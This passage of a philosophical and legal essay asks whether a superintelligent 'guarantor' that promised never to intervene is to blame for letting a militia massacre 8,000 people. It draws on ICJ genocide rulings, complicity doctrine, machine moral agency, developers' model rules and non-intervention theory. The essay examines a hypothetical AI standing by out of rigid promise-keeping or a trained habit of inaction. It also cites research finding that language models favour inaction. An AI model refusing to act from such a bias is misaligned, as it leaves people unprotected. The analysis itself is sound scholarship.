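The court treated complicity as nearly the same as the "aid or assistance" that makes one state responsible for another's wrong. A state is complicit if it gives killers the means to commit genocide. If it gives them their orders, it is more than complicit, because the genocide is then the state's own act.

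Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serbs continued during the massacre, and the court had little doubt that the killers used some of it. But an accomplice must at least know that the killers intend to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb leaders decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before the killings, which took place mostly between 13 and 16 July 1995, and Bosnia could not prove conclusively that anyone had told the government in Belgrade. The court therefore did not find Serbia complicit, and it did not have to decide whether an accomplice must also share the killers' intention.

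The duty to prevent requires much less knowledge than complicity does. It arises as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, went to Belgrade and pressed the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, to let relief agencies reach the people of Srebrenica. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević told him about warning the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying this. The court concluded that the danger must have been clear and that Serbia had not shown it did anything to avert it. Serbia claimed it had been powerless, but the judges found this hard to reconcile with its known influence over the killers.

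Because the duty is only to try, a state can violate it even if trying would have failed. The court rightly reasoned that several states together might have prevented a genocide that none of them could have prevented alone. The duty depends on a state's capacity to influence the killers, which varies with its distance from them and its political and other links to them. The guarantor has no special link to the militia, but it has this capacity because it can disable every rifle.

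The court also said that a state may act only within the limits of international law. The guarantor could argue that its promise is such a limit. That argument would work only if the Valley could validly give up its residents' protection from massacre.

The judges' claim that complicity always requires positive action is weaker than the rest of their reasoning. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted individuals of aiding crimes by omission. Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army officer, was responsible for the security of prisoners whom soldiers had taken from the hospital in Vukovar in 1991. In 2009 the tribunal's appeal judges upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting the prisoners' torture because he had failed to protect them. His omission counted because he already had a duty to act, as in McGrath's example of the plant. The guarantor never took charge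 of the 8,000, so the case against it would still have to start from a general duty to rescue.

### The ruling on Myanmar

The court returned to prevention in its judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) on 19 November 2026. By nine votes to six, it held that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. Marko Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the court had never before found a state guilty of committing genocide. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026) that the court found that the security forces had killed at least 10,000 civilians.

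Civilians joined soldiers in the attacks, and Myanmar did nothing to hold them back, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The IIMM, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, reports in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the court also held the state responsible for failing to prevent genocide by individuals who acted alongside its forces. The judgment has a section on the obligation to prevent genocide but none on complicity.

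The same state was thus responsible for committing some of the genocide and for failing to prevent the rest, which supports treating failure to prevent as a separate wrong. This lends only modest support to the case against the guarantor, because Myanmar governed the territory and its soldiers stood beside the civilians they failed to restrain, while the guarantor governs nothing in the Valley and has nobody there.

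The new ruling may also have changed when a state breaches the duty. In 2007 the court held that the duty begins when there is a serious risk of genocide, but that a state breaches it only if genocide or a related crime follows. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Myanmar judgment as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk. If the risk is now enough even when no genocide follows, a guarantor under the same rule could be in breach while the militia was still drawing up its lists of names.

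### Approving spectators

Criminal tribunals have sometimes convicted people who did little more than watch. In *Prosecutor v. Furundžija* (1998), the defendant was Anto Furundžija, the commander of a Bosnian Croat military police unit, who interrogated a woman while another man raped and assaulted her. The Yugoslav tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting these crimes, although he had not touched her. In the best-known statement of the rule, the judges held that encouragement or moral support is enough if it has a substantial effect on the crime and the person giving it knows that it assists the perpetrator, even if that person does not want the crime to happen.

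Judges at the Yugoslav tribunal looked at two German cases from just after the Second World War to explain when presence amounts to encouragement. In one, a court convicted a long-standing Nazi party member over the wrecking of a synagogue. He was there on and off while others did it and knew what they were doing, though he had not planned it, ordered it or joined in. In the other, a court acquitted a man in civilian clothes who had followed a parade in which Nazis humiliated two political opponents. The tribunal concluded that an "approving spectator" can be guilty if the perpetrators respect him so much that his presence encourages them.

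English law is also reluctant to convict people merely for being present at a crime. In *R v Clarkson* (1971), soldiers had entered a barracks room and watched while other men raped a woman. The appeal court quashed their convictions because the prosecution had to prove that they meant to encourage the rapists and had actually done so. Gardner cites the case for the second requirement, which he thinks is also morally right. In his view, encouragement that has no effect on the wrongdoer is only attempted encouragement, which may be wrong but is not complicity.

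The guarantor has far more authority than any party veteran, and the militia knows it can see everything. But the guarantor does not approve of the killing, and the militia has no reason to think it does. If the militiamen would have behaved the same way if no one had been watching, the guarantor is more like the man who followed the parade.

This could change in the course of a day. Suppose the militia's leaders have heard of the promise but doubt that it will be kept once people have been killed. They kill ten people in the first village and wait. Nothing happens, and by the afternoon they move on to the next village with much more confidence. A police officer who watched the start of a lynching and then went back to his newspaper would encourage the mob in much the same way, whatever he privately thought of it.

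### When the killers rely on the promise

Now suppose that the militia attacks only because of the promise. Its leaders have wanted to destroy the minority for years but have been afraid of the superintelligence. When the assembly announces that the superintelligence will never act in the Valley, whatever happens, the leaders begin to plan the attack.

Killers take account of what outsiders will do. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, reported an informant's warning that extremists planned to kill Belgian soldiers so that Belgium would withdraw from the force. In April the extremists killed ten Belgian soldiers. Belgium withdrew, the Security Council cut the force to a few hundred, and the genocide continued, killing at least half a million people. The extremists could only guess how Belgium would react, whereas the militia in the Valley has been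 promised that the superintelligence won't intervene, and the superintelligence keeps its promises.

The guarantor's promise helped the militia, even though it only put the militia back where it would have been if no superintelligence had existed. Similarly, a bodyguard who tells an assassin that he will be away on Tuesday helps the assassin, even though his employer is no worse protected that day than someone who never had a bodyguard.

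It also doesn't matter that the militia chose freely to attack. As Gardner points out, a man who hires a killer contributes to the murder through the killer's free choice, and neither of them makes the other less responsible. The promise did not have to be necessary for the attack, either. Gardner thinks that someone who lends tools to a burglar is complicit if the tools help, even if the burglar could have got in without them. But the promise must have had some effect on the militia. If only a few members of the assembly had known of it, and the militia had attacked without hearing of it, it would not have encouraged them.

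A public promise can therefore contribute to a massacre, but making such a promise doesn't necessarily make someone an accomplice. A parliament that abolishes the death penalty might embolden a few murderers, but few people would call its members accomplices to murder. They don't know of any particular killing that their vote will encourage, and they have good reasons for it.

The guarantor was in a similar position when it made its promise, because nobody had yet planned a massacre. The International Court of Justice would count only support that continued after the supporter knew what the killers intended, so making the promise was not complicity. It may have been reckless, because "whatever happens" includes massacres and a superintelligence should have been better than anyone at estimating the risk. If the guarantor had known that the militia was already drawing up its lists, the promise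 would have been more like selling a rifle to a man who has just named the person he wants to shoot.

Having made its promise early excuses the guarantor only for a while. A seller no longer controls a rifle after selling it, but a promise reassures the militia for as long as it stands. Suppose a woman has told her brother that he may borrow her van whenever he likes. Years later she learns that he is about to use it to drive gunmen to a wedding. She could withdraw her permission with a text message, and he would have no other way to get them there, but she does nothing. Although she was innocent when she gave the permission, she is not innocent in leaving it in place that evening. Likewise, if the guarantor leaves its promise in place once it knows that the militia is relying on it, it knowingly gives the killers the assurance they need.

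Under Kutz's theory, the superintelligence would still not be complicit, because it does not intend to take part. But then the woman with the van would not be complicit either, if she hoped everyone at the wedding would survive. That is a good reason to think complicity does not always require an intention to participate.

A lawyer might object that the guarantor acted years before it had the relevant knowledge, and did nothing after that. But James Miller, the squatter, was convicted despite a similar gap. He started the fire in his sleep, then woke up and walked away from it. Unlike a fire, the militia made its own decision, but that decision depended on an assurance that the guarantor could have withdrawn.

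The more serious objection is that the guarantor was not free to withdraw its promise. The woman owes her brother nothing, whereas the guarantor gave its word to 100,000 people. This might justify keeping the promise, but the promise may still have helped the militia. A bank clerk who opens the safe to save a hostage helps the robbers and is right to do so. Lepora and Goodin discuss a harder case, the aid agencies that worked in refugee camps after the Rwandan genocide. Some of the people who controlled the camps had organised the killing, and food for the refugees also helped to sustain these organisers. Lepora and Goodin think an agency can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to stay. The guarantor would have to argue that keeping its word was as important as feeding the refugees.

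The guarantor could also have taken a smaller step than disabling the weapons, by announcing that its promise no longer covered the attack. That would have broken its word, but if only fear of the guarantor had restrained the militia, the announcement might have been enough to send the men home. If they had carried on, the guarantor would no longer have been encouraging them, but it would still have had a duty to rescue the 8,000.

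## Whether a machine can be blamed for standing by

The charges so far have treated the guarantor as an unusually capable person, but it is a machine. That might help its defence in either of two ways. A machine might be permitted to refuse help, as people are, or blaming it might make no more sense than blaming a flood. It is hard to see how both could be true, because only something that makes choices can be permitted to refuse, and a flood doesn't make choices.

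### May a machine refuse to help?

Some reasons for treating killing as worse than letting die concern the victim, and others concern the agent. Frances Kamm applied this distinction to machines in 2020, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can, so reasons based on that status arguably apply to both. Reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. The permission to let people die depends heavily on the agent-based reasons, because a demanding duty of rescue would take over the agent's life.

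In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard reaches a similar conclusion by considering driverless cars. In one case, a car is taking a patient to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in its path. The patient will die if the car stops. Woollard thinks it must stop anyway, as a human driver would have to, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian whether a person or a machine is driving.

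In another case, an empty driverless car could save a crowd from a skidding motorcyclist by accelerating into him, which would kill him. The philosopher Geoff Keeling thought it too demanding to require this. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, but doubts that the requirement would be too demanding on anyone. The car does not own its body the way a person does. The programmers have to make the car respond somehow, so programming it to intervene need not be more demanding for them than programming it to brake. The owner might lose a car, but people have a much weaker claim to withhold their property than their bodies, and a society could make such rescues a condition of allowing driverless cars on the road.

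The guarantor resembles the empty car, except that it can save people without killing a motorcyclist. So it seems to have the same duty not to kill as a human, but much less permission to let people die.

The guarantor might still have rights of a kind. Christian List, whose view Woollard finds highly plausible, compares the rights of machines to those of a university, which has rights only because this serves people who matter for their own sake. On this view, the guarantor could be permitted to stay out of the Valley if that permission served human beings. This fits the agreement quite well, since the assembly wanted to protect the residents' independence. But if the permission exists for the residents' sake, it does little to justify letting 8,000 of them die.

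List's argument assumes that machines have no experiences. If the guarantor has them, it may have a life of its own and some right to protect it. But a person with the same right would still have to give up one second to save 8,000 people. Machine consciousness would matter much more if the rescue took the guarantor a century.

Woollard also considers a car with passengers. If the car swerves into danger to save strangers, someone else is putting the passengers at risk because they happen to be inside something useful, so they are not sacrificing themselves. Patients in hospitals elsewhere would be in the same position if the guarantor ran those hospitals and had to cut their power to disable the militia's weapons. The patients, rather than the guarantor, would then have a strong objection to the rescue.

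### Asimov's missing clause

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics says that a robot may not injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". In his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", researchers in space sometimes have to work in gamma radiation that is safe for them if they don't stay long. Their robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. To stop this, the manufacturer supplies some robots whose First Law leaves out the clause about inaction.

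Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, warns that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Dropping the weight would not break the law, because the robot would still be able to prevent any injury. But once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind and let it hit the person.

Calvin's robot resembles the poisoner who fails to warn the victim. The modified law applies to each moment separately, so it never requires a robot to undo a danger it created. A guarantor under this law could confiscate the minority's rifles intending to protect its members, and later decide not to. A narrower clause requiring robots to stop harms they have set in motion would be enough to prevent that.

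Under the full clause, even a guarantor that had done nothing to endanger the 8,000 would have to stop the massacre, whatever it had promised, because Asimov's robots must put human safety before human orders. But it would also have to break up fist fights and confiscate cigarettes, because the clause sets no minimum level of harm and gives no weight to people's wish to take their own risks. The researchers had the same complaint about their robots. Under a clause that applied only to atrocities, the guarantor would protect the 8,000 and otherwise almost always leave the Valley alone.

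### What developers ask of their models

Today's AI companies have written rules that resemble the modified First Law more than the original. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address, which it says Claude's role should limit in many ways.

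The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) mentions the one against killing or disempowering humanity. These prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and do not give it goals to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it is not required to prevent every such attack. One advantage is that Claude can always obey all of them at once by declining to act. A guarantor that followed only these prohibitions could let the massacre happen without breaking any of them.

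OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes it a goal to prevent the company's models from "causing serious harm to users or others". If someone seems to be in imminent danger, the model should also offer safety advice and encourage the user to get help, but it must not take action, such as making a phone call, without the user's confirmation. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business that deployed Claude has instructed otherwise. A guarantor that behaved like these assistants would tell the minority to run but would not disable the militia's rifles.

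Both documents are weak precedents for a superintelligence. Anthropic urges caution partly because Claude has a limited view of the wider situation, has difficulty checking what people tell it, and may be the target of deception. A chatbot that receives a message about a massacre may be reading a novelist's draft, whereas the guarantor knows that the killing is real.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose a legal version of the same approach. They want AI systems to respect negative rights, such as the right not to be killed, which protect people from interference. An AI would learn to predict whether a court-like body would find that a plan violated one of these rights, and would discard any plan it expected to fail. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to something, because they see the state as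 the natural provider. They say developers would have to combine these safety limits with positive goals.

Doing nothing passes this test, so a guarantor with no other principles could stand by. Disabling the rifles would probably pass too, because although it interferes with the militia's property, courts generally allow people to damage property to save lives. The test's weak point is that it relies on a state to carry out the rescue, which makes sense for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less for a machine more powerful than any state. In the Valley, the local authorities cannot protect the minority, and the only agent able to do so has promised to stay out.

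### Experiments on robots and language models

People seem to judge robots at least as harshly as humans for failing to act. In 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it to a side track, where it would kill one. Some participants read about a human repairman at the switch and others about a repair robot. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more if it did not.

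In a follow-up the next year, the robot's appearance mattered. Participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train, the opposite of how they judged a human, but a humanoid robot did not produce this reversal. Other research is less consistent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) mentions an experiment set in agriculture in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

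Malle's group returned to the question in 2025 with 13 studies and 7,670 participants. People applied broadly similar norms to humans and robots, but one difference in blame was fairly consistent: they blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers suggested that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot in the same position, although their evidence for this was mixed.

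The guarantor can save the 8,000 without killing anyone, so its choice is much easier than the one at the switch. If people don't sympathise with a robot that refuses to kill one miner, they are unlikely to sympathise with a superintelligence that refuses to disable rifles.

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. When moral rules conflicted with the greater good, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, they varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no" in either case, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. In a third study, with 491 people, the models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas adapted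 from Reddit posts.

The researchers also compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source of both biases. They tested models from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But the finding suggests that the guarantor might stand by because its training left it with a habit of doing nothing, even if it believes its promise is the reason. Its designers could have tested for this by asking it, in imagined massacres, whether it should step in and then whether it should stay out. If it answered "no" to both, something other than respect for promises would be keeping it out of the Valley.

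### Can a machine deserve blame?

On a common account, a moral agent can understand what it is doing, foresee the likely results, weigh reasons for and against, and act on its conclusion. Some philosophers also apply this test to companies and states. Small children fail it even though they are human. It doesn't require perfect reasoning, since adults pass it and often reason badly. A superintelligence that negotiates an agreement and understands the objections to keeping it would seem to pass easily.

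Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves would disagree, at least about the machines of the near future. Woollard sets out their argument:

1. An agent acts intentionally, which means acting for a reason.
2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs, desires or similar attitudes.
3. These attitudes require conscious experience.
4. Machines, at least for now, have no conscious experience.
5. So machines are not agents, and nobody can properly blame them.

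Talbot and his co-authors think such machines are more like earthquakes than people. List rejects the third premise because he thinks that something can have beliefs and desires if it functions in the right way. He explains the responsibility of companies in the same way, although companies are not themselves conscious. Talbot and his co-authors could reply that companies consist of conscious people, whereas a machine may contain none. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the third premise with little support. If a superintelligence can predict the militia's next move, explain why killing is wrong and change its plans when it hears a better argument, it is hard to see why it would also need experience to have beliefs and desires.

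If Talbot and his co-authors are right, the guarantor escapes blame but also loses its best defence. On their view, nothing a machine does can be wrong in the way a person's act can be, and only the results can be good or bad. The ideal machine would therefore bring about the best results it could. If the guarantor has no duties, it has no duty to keep its promise. The promise would matter only through its effects, such as whether people would go on trusting machines after one had broken its word.

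The philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's reactions to one another, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, uses this approach to argue that an AI could be responsible if it could take part in these exchanges. Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can reduce resentment. The first is an excuse, such as missing an appointment because the train was late, which leaves the person a normal member of the moral community. The second is that the person may be incapable of normal moral relationships, for example because of a delusion, so others may have to manage them rather than resent them.

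The guarantor's appeal to its promise is the same kind of excuse as the late train, whereas an appeal to being only a machine would be the same kind as the delusion. It would be odd for the guarantor to make both appeals, because anyone who gives a promise as a reason is claiming to understand obligations. Its designers could more sensibly say that it is only a machine, but that would draw attention to their own part in what happened.

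An AI might also be responsible in some senses but not others. David Shoemaker separates three ways of holding someone responsible. An act is attributable to people if it reflects their deepest commitments. They are answerable for it if it came from a choice between alternatives, and accountable for it if resentment or a similar reaction would be fitting. Wilby suggests that an AI that can notice harm to others and deliberate about means, but cannot have ends of its own, might be answerable and accountable for its acts even if they are not attributable to it.

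The guarantor is clearly answerable, since it considered saving the 8,000 and decided against it. It is less clear whether standing by also reflects its own commitments if its designers trained it to value promises so highly. But people's commitments are usually still their own even though parents and teachers helped shape them. If the guarantor can examine and revise its respect for promises, keeping this promise reflects on the guarantor as well as on its designers.

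### Responsibility as a formula

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) defines responsibility in a way that avoids most of these disputes. Beckers assumes that an AI controls whatever it does when its program runs correctly. An agent is then responsible for an outcome if its conduct caused the outcome and it believed it had a better option.

In the Valley, the 8,000 die if and only if the militia attacks and the guarantor does not disable the weapons. Both conditions hold on the morning of the massacre.

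The causal condition requires that the guarantor's inaction was a necessary part of a set of facts that ensured the deaths. M = 1 and G = 0 together ensure them, but M = 1 alone does not, since the guarantor might have acted. To rule out some false positives, Beckers also requires that the opposite choice would not have led to the same result by the same causal route. If the guarantor had disabled the weapons, nobody would have died, so the causal condition holds.

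The knowledge condition holds if the guarantor believed another option would have made the deaths less likely. It put the probability of the deaths at 1 if it stood by and 0 if it acted, so it is responsible. Agents who believe the outcome is equally likely whatever they do are still responsible if they could have made it less likely that they themselves would be the cause. Beckers includes this second test so that members of a firing squad cannot all escape responsibility by pointing to one another.

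Responsibility also comes in degrees. Beckers takes the amount by which the agent's choice raised the probability of the outcome, and adds the amount by which it raised the probability that the agent would cause it. The second amount is multiplied by α, a number that says how much causing the outcome should count. The results for the death of one victim are surprising:

| Agent | What the agent believed | Degree of responsibility |
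|---|---|---|
| The guarantor, as the only possible rescuer | The victim will die if it stands by and live if it acts | 1 + α |
| The guarantor, if a neighbouring army is 90% likely to stop the killing | The victim has a 10% chance of dying if it stands by | 0.1 + 0.1α |
| A militiaman who is sure that a comrade would take his place | The victim will die whatever he does | α |

The guarantor scores higher than a man who shoots people whom somebody else would have shot anyway. Few people would conclude that it deserves more blame, and Beckers does not either, because he treats responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame. Judging blame also requires considering how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have lost by acting differently. The formula shows that the guarantor's choice decided whether the victim lived. It does not include the promise, so if the promise matters,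 it must be as a reason for reducing the blame.

### Harm compared with what?

A bystander can be responsible for a death without having harmed anyone, if harming means more than failing to help. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm by comparing the victim's welfare with a default level. An agent's conduct harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
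2. The conduct, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They illustrate the default with a customer, Batman, who leaves a waiter no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default is a waiter's income with a tip, so Batman harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is lower, so the same conduct merely fails to benefit the waiter. The definition also counts omissions as causes, so standing by can count as harming someone.

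Suppose survival has a welfare of 1 and death 0. If the default for the 8,000 is ordinary life in the Valley, their default welfare is 1, and the guarantor harms them by standing by. A defender might say that the promise lowered the default to 0, because residents who had asked for no help could expect none. The victims would then not fall below the default, so the guarantor would not harm them.

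But the default describes the victims' situation, not any particular agent's duties. If it is 0 for the guarantor, it is also 0 for the militia, which leads to the absurd conclusion that the men who shot the 8,000 did not harm them either. To avoid this, the defender would have to use one default for the militia and another for the guarantor, and justify the difference by saying that the victims had a right not to be shot but no right to be saved. The default would then only repeat a conclusion about rights that the defender had reached some other way.

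A rival definition by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson uses a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues point out that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. They object that a doctor who correctly prescribes a drug still harms a patient who has a rare and severe reaction to it. Under the rival definition, the guarantor would do no harm by standing by if its default action were to keep its promise, but standing by could count as harm if the default were to stop massacres. Somebody has to choose the default before calculating harm, and the dispute in the Valley is mostly about that choice.

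### Guarantor, designers and signatories

The militia is to blame for the killing, whatever anyone else did. Several others can each be fully to blame for failing to stop it, as in Bennett's case of the ten switches. People do not always judge this way. In experiments, Carro and Lagnado described a hack that emptied people's bank accounts and asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its human user were each to blame. Each version had more than 50 participants.

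| What the human and the AI decided | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack accounts | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the means, but no more when it also chose the goal. In another experiment, participants also judged the AI's developer to be a major cause of the loss. Including the developer reduced the causal role they gave the user, but not the one they gave the AI. All these AIs did something harmful, so the results may not apply to an AI that stands by. But they suggest that people would not excuse the guarantor merely because somebody had built it.

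If the guarantor is a moral agent, it deserves most of the blame for failing to rescue the 8,000, unless its promise justified standing by. It knew the most and could have stopped the killing most easily. Its good motive should count in its favour, as it would for a person who made a terrible mistake out of loyalty.

The designers' blame depends on how much control they kept. Sven Nyholm, whose work Woollard discusses, argues that people who can adjust a machine's settings or switch it off should answer for it somewhat as a superior answers for a subordinate. If the designers could have ordered the guarantor to disable the weapons on the morning of the massacre, they were bystanders with nearly as much power as the guarantor. Their choice would also have been easier, unless they had made the promise too.

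If the designers no longer had any control, they can answer only for what they built. Woollard's point about programmers weakens the defence that they merely failed to include a safeguard. A machine able to make promises will have some disposition about when to break them, and the designers had to decide which disposition to aim for. Suppose they thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unconditional promise would lead to a massacre, and no chance if the guarantor made an exception for atrocities. On Beckers's measure, their degree of responsibility would be only 0.001 + 0.001α, but this measure leaves out the size of the disaster.

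Some writers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes a disaster that it cannot be held responsible for and that no human could control. There would be such a gap in the Valley if the guarantor were not a moral agent and its designers could not have foreseen how it would treat its promises. The militia would still be guilty of murder, but nobody would be to blame for the failure to rescue the victims. Nyholm proposes building machines so that people keep the right kind of control over them. That would be difficult here, because the assembly might have feared the people controlling the guarantor as much as the guarantor itself.

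The signatories, the assembly members who accepted the promise, are not all equally to blame. A member who knew of the militia's plans and voted for the agreement so that the militia could carry them out is an accomplice to murder. A member who never considered that a massacre might happen was careless, more so if the Valley had a history of violence against the minority. Members who argued for an exception and lost the vote may have done all they could, and residents who had no say in the agreement share none of the blame for it.

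The assembly's carelessness does little to excuse the guarantor, which was better placed to foresee a massacre. A lawyer who sees a client about to sign away something vital should warn the client first, and the guarantor had at least as much reason to warn the assembly.

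## Reasons to stand by that do not depend on a promise

The guarantor might have reasons to stay out even if it had never promised the Valley anything. Political philosophers have argued that outsiders should let a community run its own affairs, even badly. Theologians have argued for much longer that a good God can permit atrocities. If either argument works for a superintelligence, the guarantor can justify standing by without appealing to its promise.

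### Freedom that people win for themselves

The classic argument for leaving other countries alone is in John Stuart Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). Mill thought that free institutions last only where people care enough about freedom to fight for it, and that the best evidence they care is that they have fought their own rulers. If foreigners overthrow a tyrant for them, he argued, they miss the struggle that would have taught them to defend their freedom. Either they soon lose it or the foreigners have to stay and prop it up. Mill did allow outsiders to help a people whose ruler relies on foreign troops, or to end a long civil war that neither side can win.

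This argument gives the guarantor little reason to stand by. The minority is trying to survive rather than set up a government of its own, and its members cannot learn to govern themselves if they are killed. Mill expected outside help to fail when it meant choosing a people's rulers or laws, but the guarantor can stop the massacre without choosing either for the Valley.

Mill applied his rule only to "members of an equal community of nations, like Christian Europe". He left out peoples he called barbarians, whom he thought outsiders could rule for their own good. A superintelligence might see every human community the way Mill saw those peoples. If only an outsider's equals have a claim to self-government, no human community has one against a superintelligence.

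The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave a better reason in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he argued that a state's right to be left alone comes from its people's right to the common life they have made over generations. Foreigners seldom know enough about that life to say whether a government suits it, so they should presume that it does, even if the government is not democratic. A superintelligence might know the Valley better than its residents do, which weakens the point about ignorance, but their common life would still be theirs.

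Walzer makes an exception for massacre and enslavement. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Council, he writes that when a government turns savagely on its own people, "we must doubt the very existence of a political community" that could determine its own future. The victims do not have to fight first to show that they deserve help. His main example is India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which ended the killing that had driven out the refugees Singer wrote about.

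The exception is narrow. In *Arguing About War*, Walzer (2004) rejected the case for invading Iraq because he held that only massacre, ethnic cleansing or mass enslavement "in progress" justifies sending an army into another country. Under this rule, the guarantor should ignore a rigged election in the Valley, but it may act once the militia starts killing.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer was thinking mainly of tyrants. He reconsiders this in his later essay *The politics of rescue*, because the hatred behind a massacre can have deep local roots. The Valley's killers are residents, and they could find new weapons after the guarantor disabled the old ones. The guarantor might then have to come back. That is a reason to worry about how a rescue would end, but it hardly justifies letting the 8,000 die. As a last resort, Walzer would leave the rescue to any neighbour with the power to carry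 it out, though he warns that such neighbours may want to dominate the region.

Many objections to intervention concern the intervener rather than any promise it has made. McMahan observes in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* that most states that intervene do so for their own benefit, and that even a state with a good cause will almost certainly exploit its advantage. People have more reason to fear this from a superintelligence than from an army, because nobody could make the superintelligence leave. But if it only disables the militia's weapons, it takes nothing from the Valley.

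### Tolerating illiberal communities

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, is more tolerant. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as a collection of communities, none of which may impose its idea of justice on the others. He thinks people's most important interest is in living by their conscience. They will never agree about justice, and a central power strong enough to enforce one answer may do more damage than the local injustices it was meant to correct. Kukathas would therefore tolerate communities that arrange their daughters' marriages or refuse medical treatment for their children. In his view, a community has authority over its members because they go along with it and are free to leave.

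This is probably the best case for a guarantor that stays out without having promised to, since no central power could be more dangerous than a superintelligence. But people a militia is hunting are not free to leave. In an earlier article, "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), Kukathas accepted that communities must obey prohibitions on slavery and physical coercion. He could still deny that outsiders have the authority to enforce them. In the Valley, however, keeping outsiders from enforcing them would protect the militia's power over people who want nothing to do with it, which is the opposite of the free association he set out to defend.

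His view is harder to assess when the victims are small children, who never chose their community and cannot walk out of it.

### Muwaji's law

Brazilians have argued about such a case since 2007, when the congressman Henrique Afonso proposed a bill against "harmful traditional practices" in indigenous communities, above all the killing of newborns. Its supporters named it after Muwaji, a Suruwaha woman from the Amazon. They say she defied her community to save her daughter, who had cerebral palsy.

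*Análise do debate parlamentar sobre o “infanticídio” indígena* (Andrade and Carvalho, 2021) follows the bill through the lower house. The original version would have made it a crime not to report a child at risk and required courts to send children for adoption if officials could not persuade their community to give up the practice. A committee replaced these measures with an education programme, but in 2015 the full house restored the coercive clauses and passed the bill. The bill's official record, *Projeto de Lei da Câmara n° 119, de 2015* (Senado Federal, 2015), shows that a Senate committee approved it in 2019, that it lapsed in 2022, and that senators revived it in March 2023. It then went to another committee to wait for a senator to report on it.

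The two sides disagree on how often the killings happen. The bill's justification cited the federal health agency for its figures on the Yanomami, one of the largest indigenous peoples in the Amazon, but the figures the agency later gave Congress were much lower.

| Year | Yanomami children killed, according to the bill | Yanomami infanticides, according to the agency | Deaths from all causes up to age five in the Yanomami health district |
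|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 68 | 22 | 74 |
| 2004 | 98 | 16 | 58 |

The bill's figure for 2004 is higher than the total number of young children who died in the district. Even so, the agency's lower figures would be more than a quarter of those deaths. The agency recorded infanticide in only two of its districts, and found just two cases in one of them. At a hearing in 2017, Damares Alves, a supporter of the bill, nevertheless said there were probably more than 1,000 deaths a year across Brazil.

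People also disagree about what the practice is. In *May Every People Weave the Threads of Their Own History*, the anthropologist Rita Segato (2014) relays a colleague's account that Yanomami women give birth in the forest, away from the village. If the mother does not pick the baby up, it has not yet entered human society, so the Yanomami do not believe anyone has killed a person. But Segato also recalls Edna Luiza Alves Yawanawa, a woman from another people, who said that the required killing of one twin caused the mother intense suffering.

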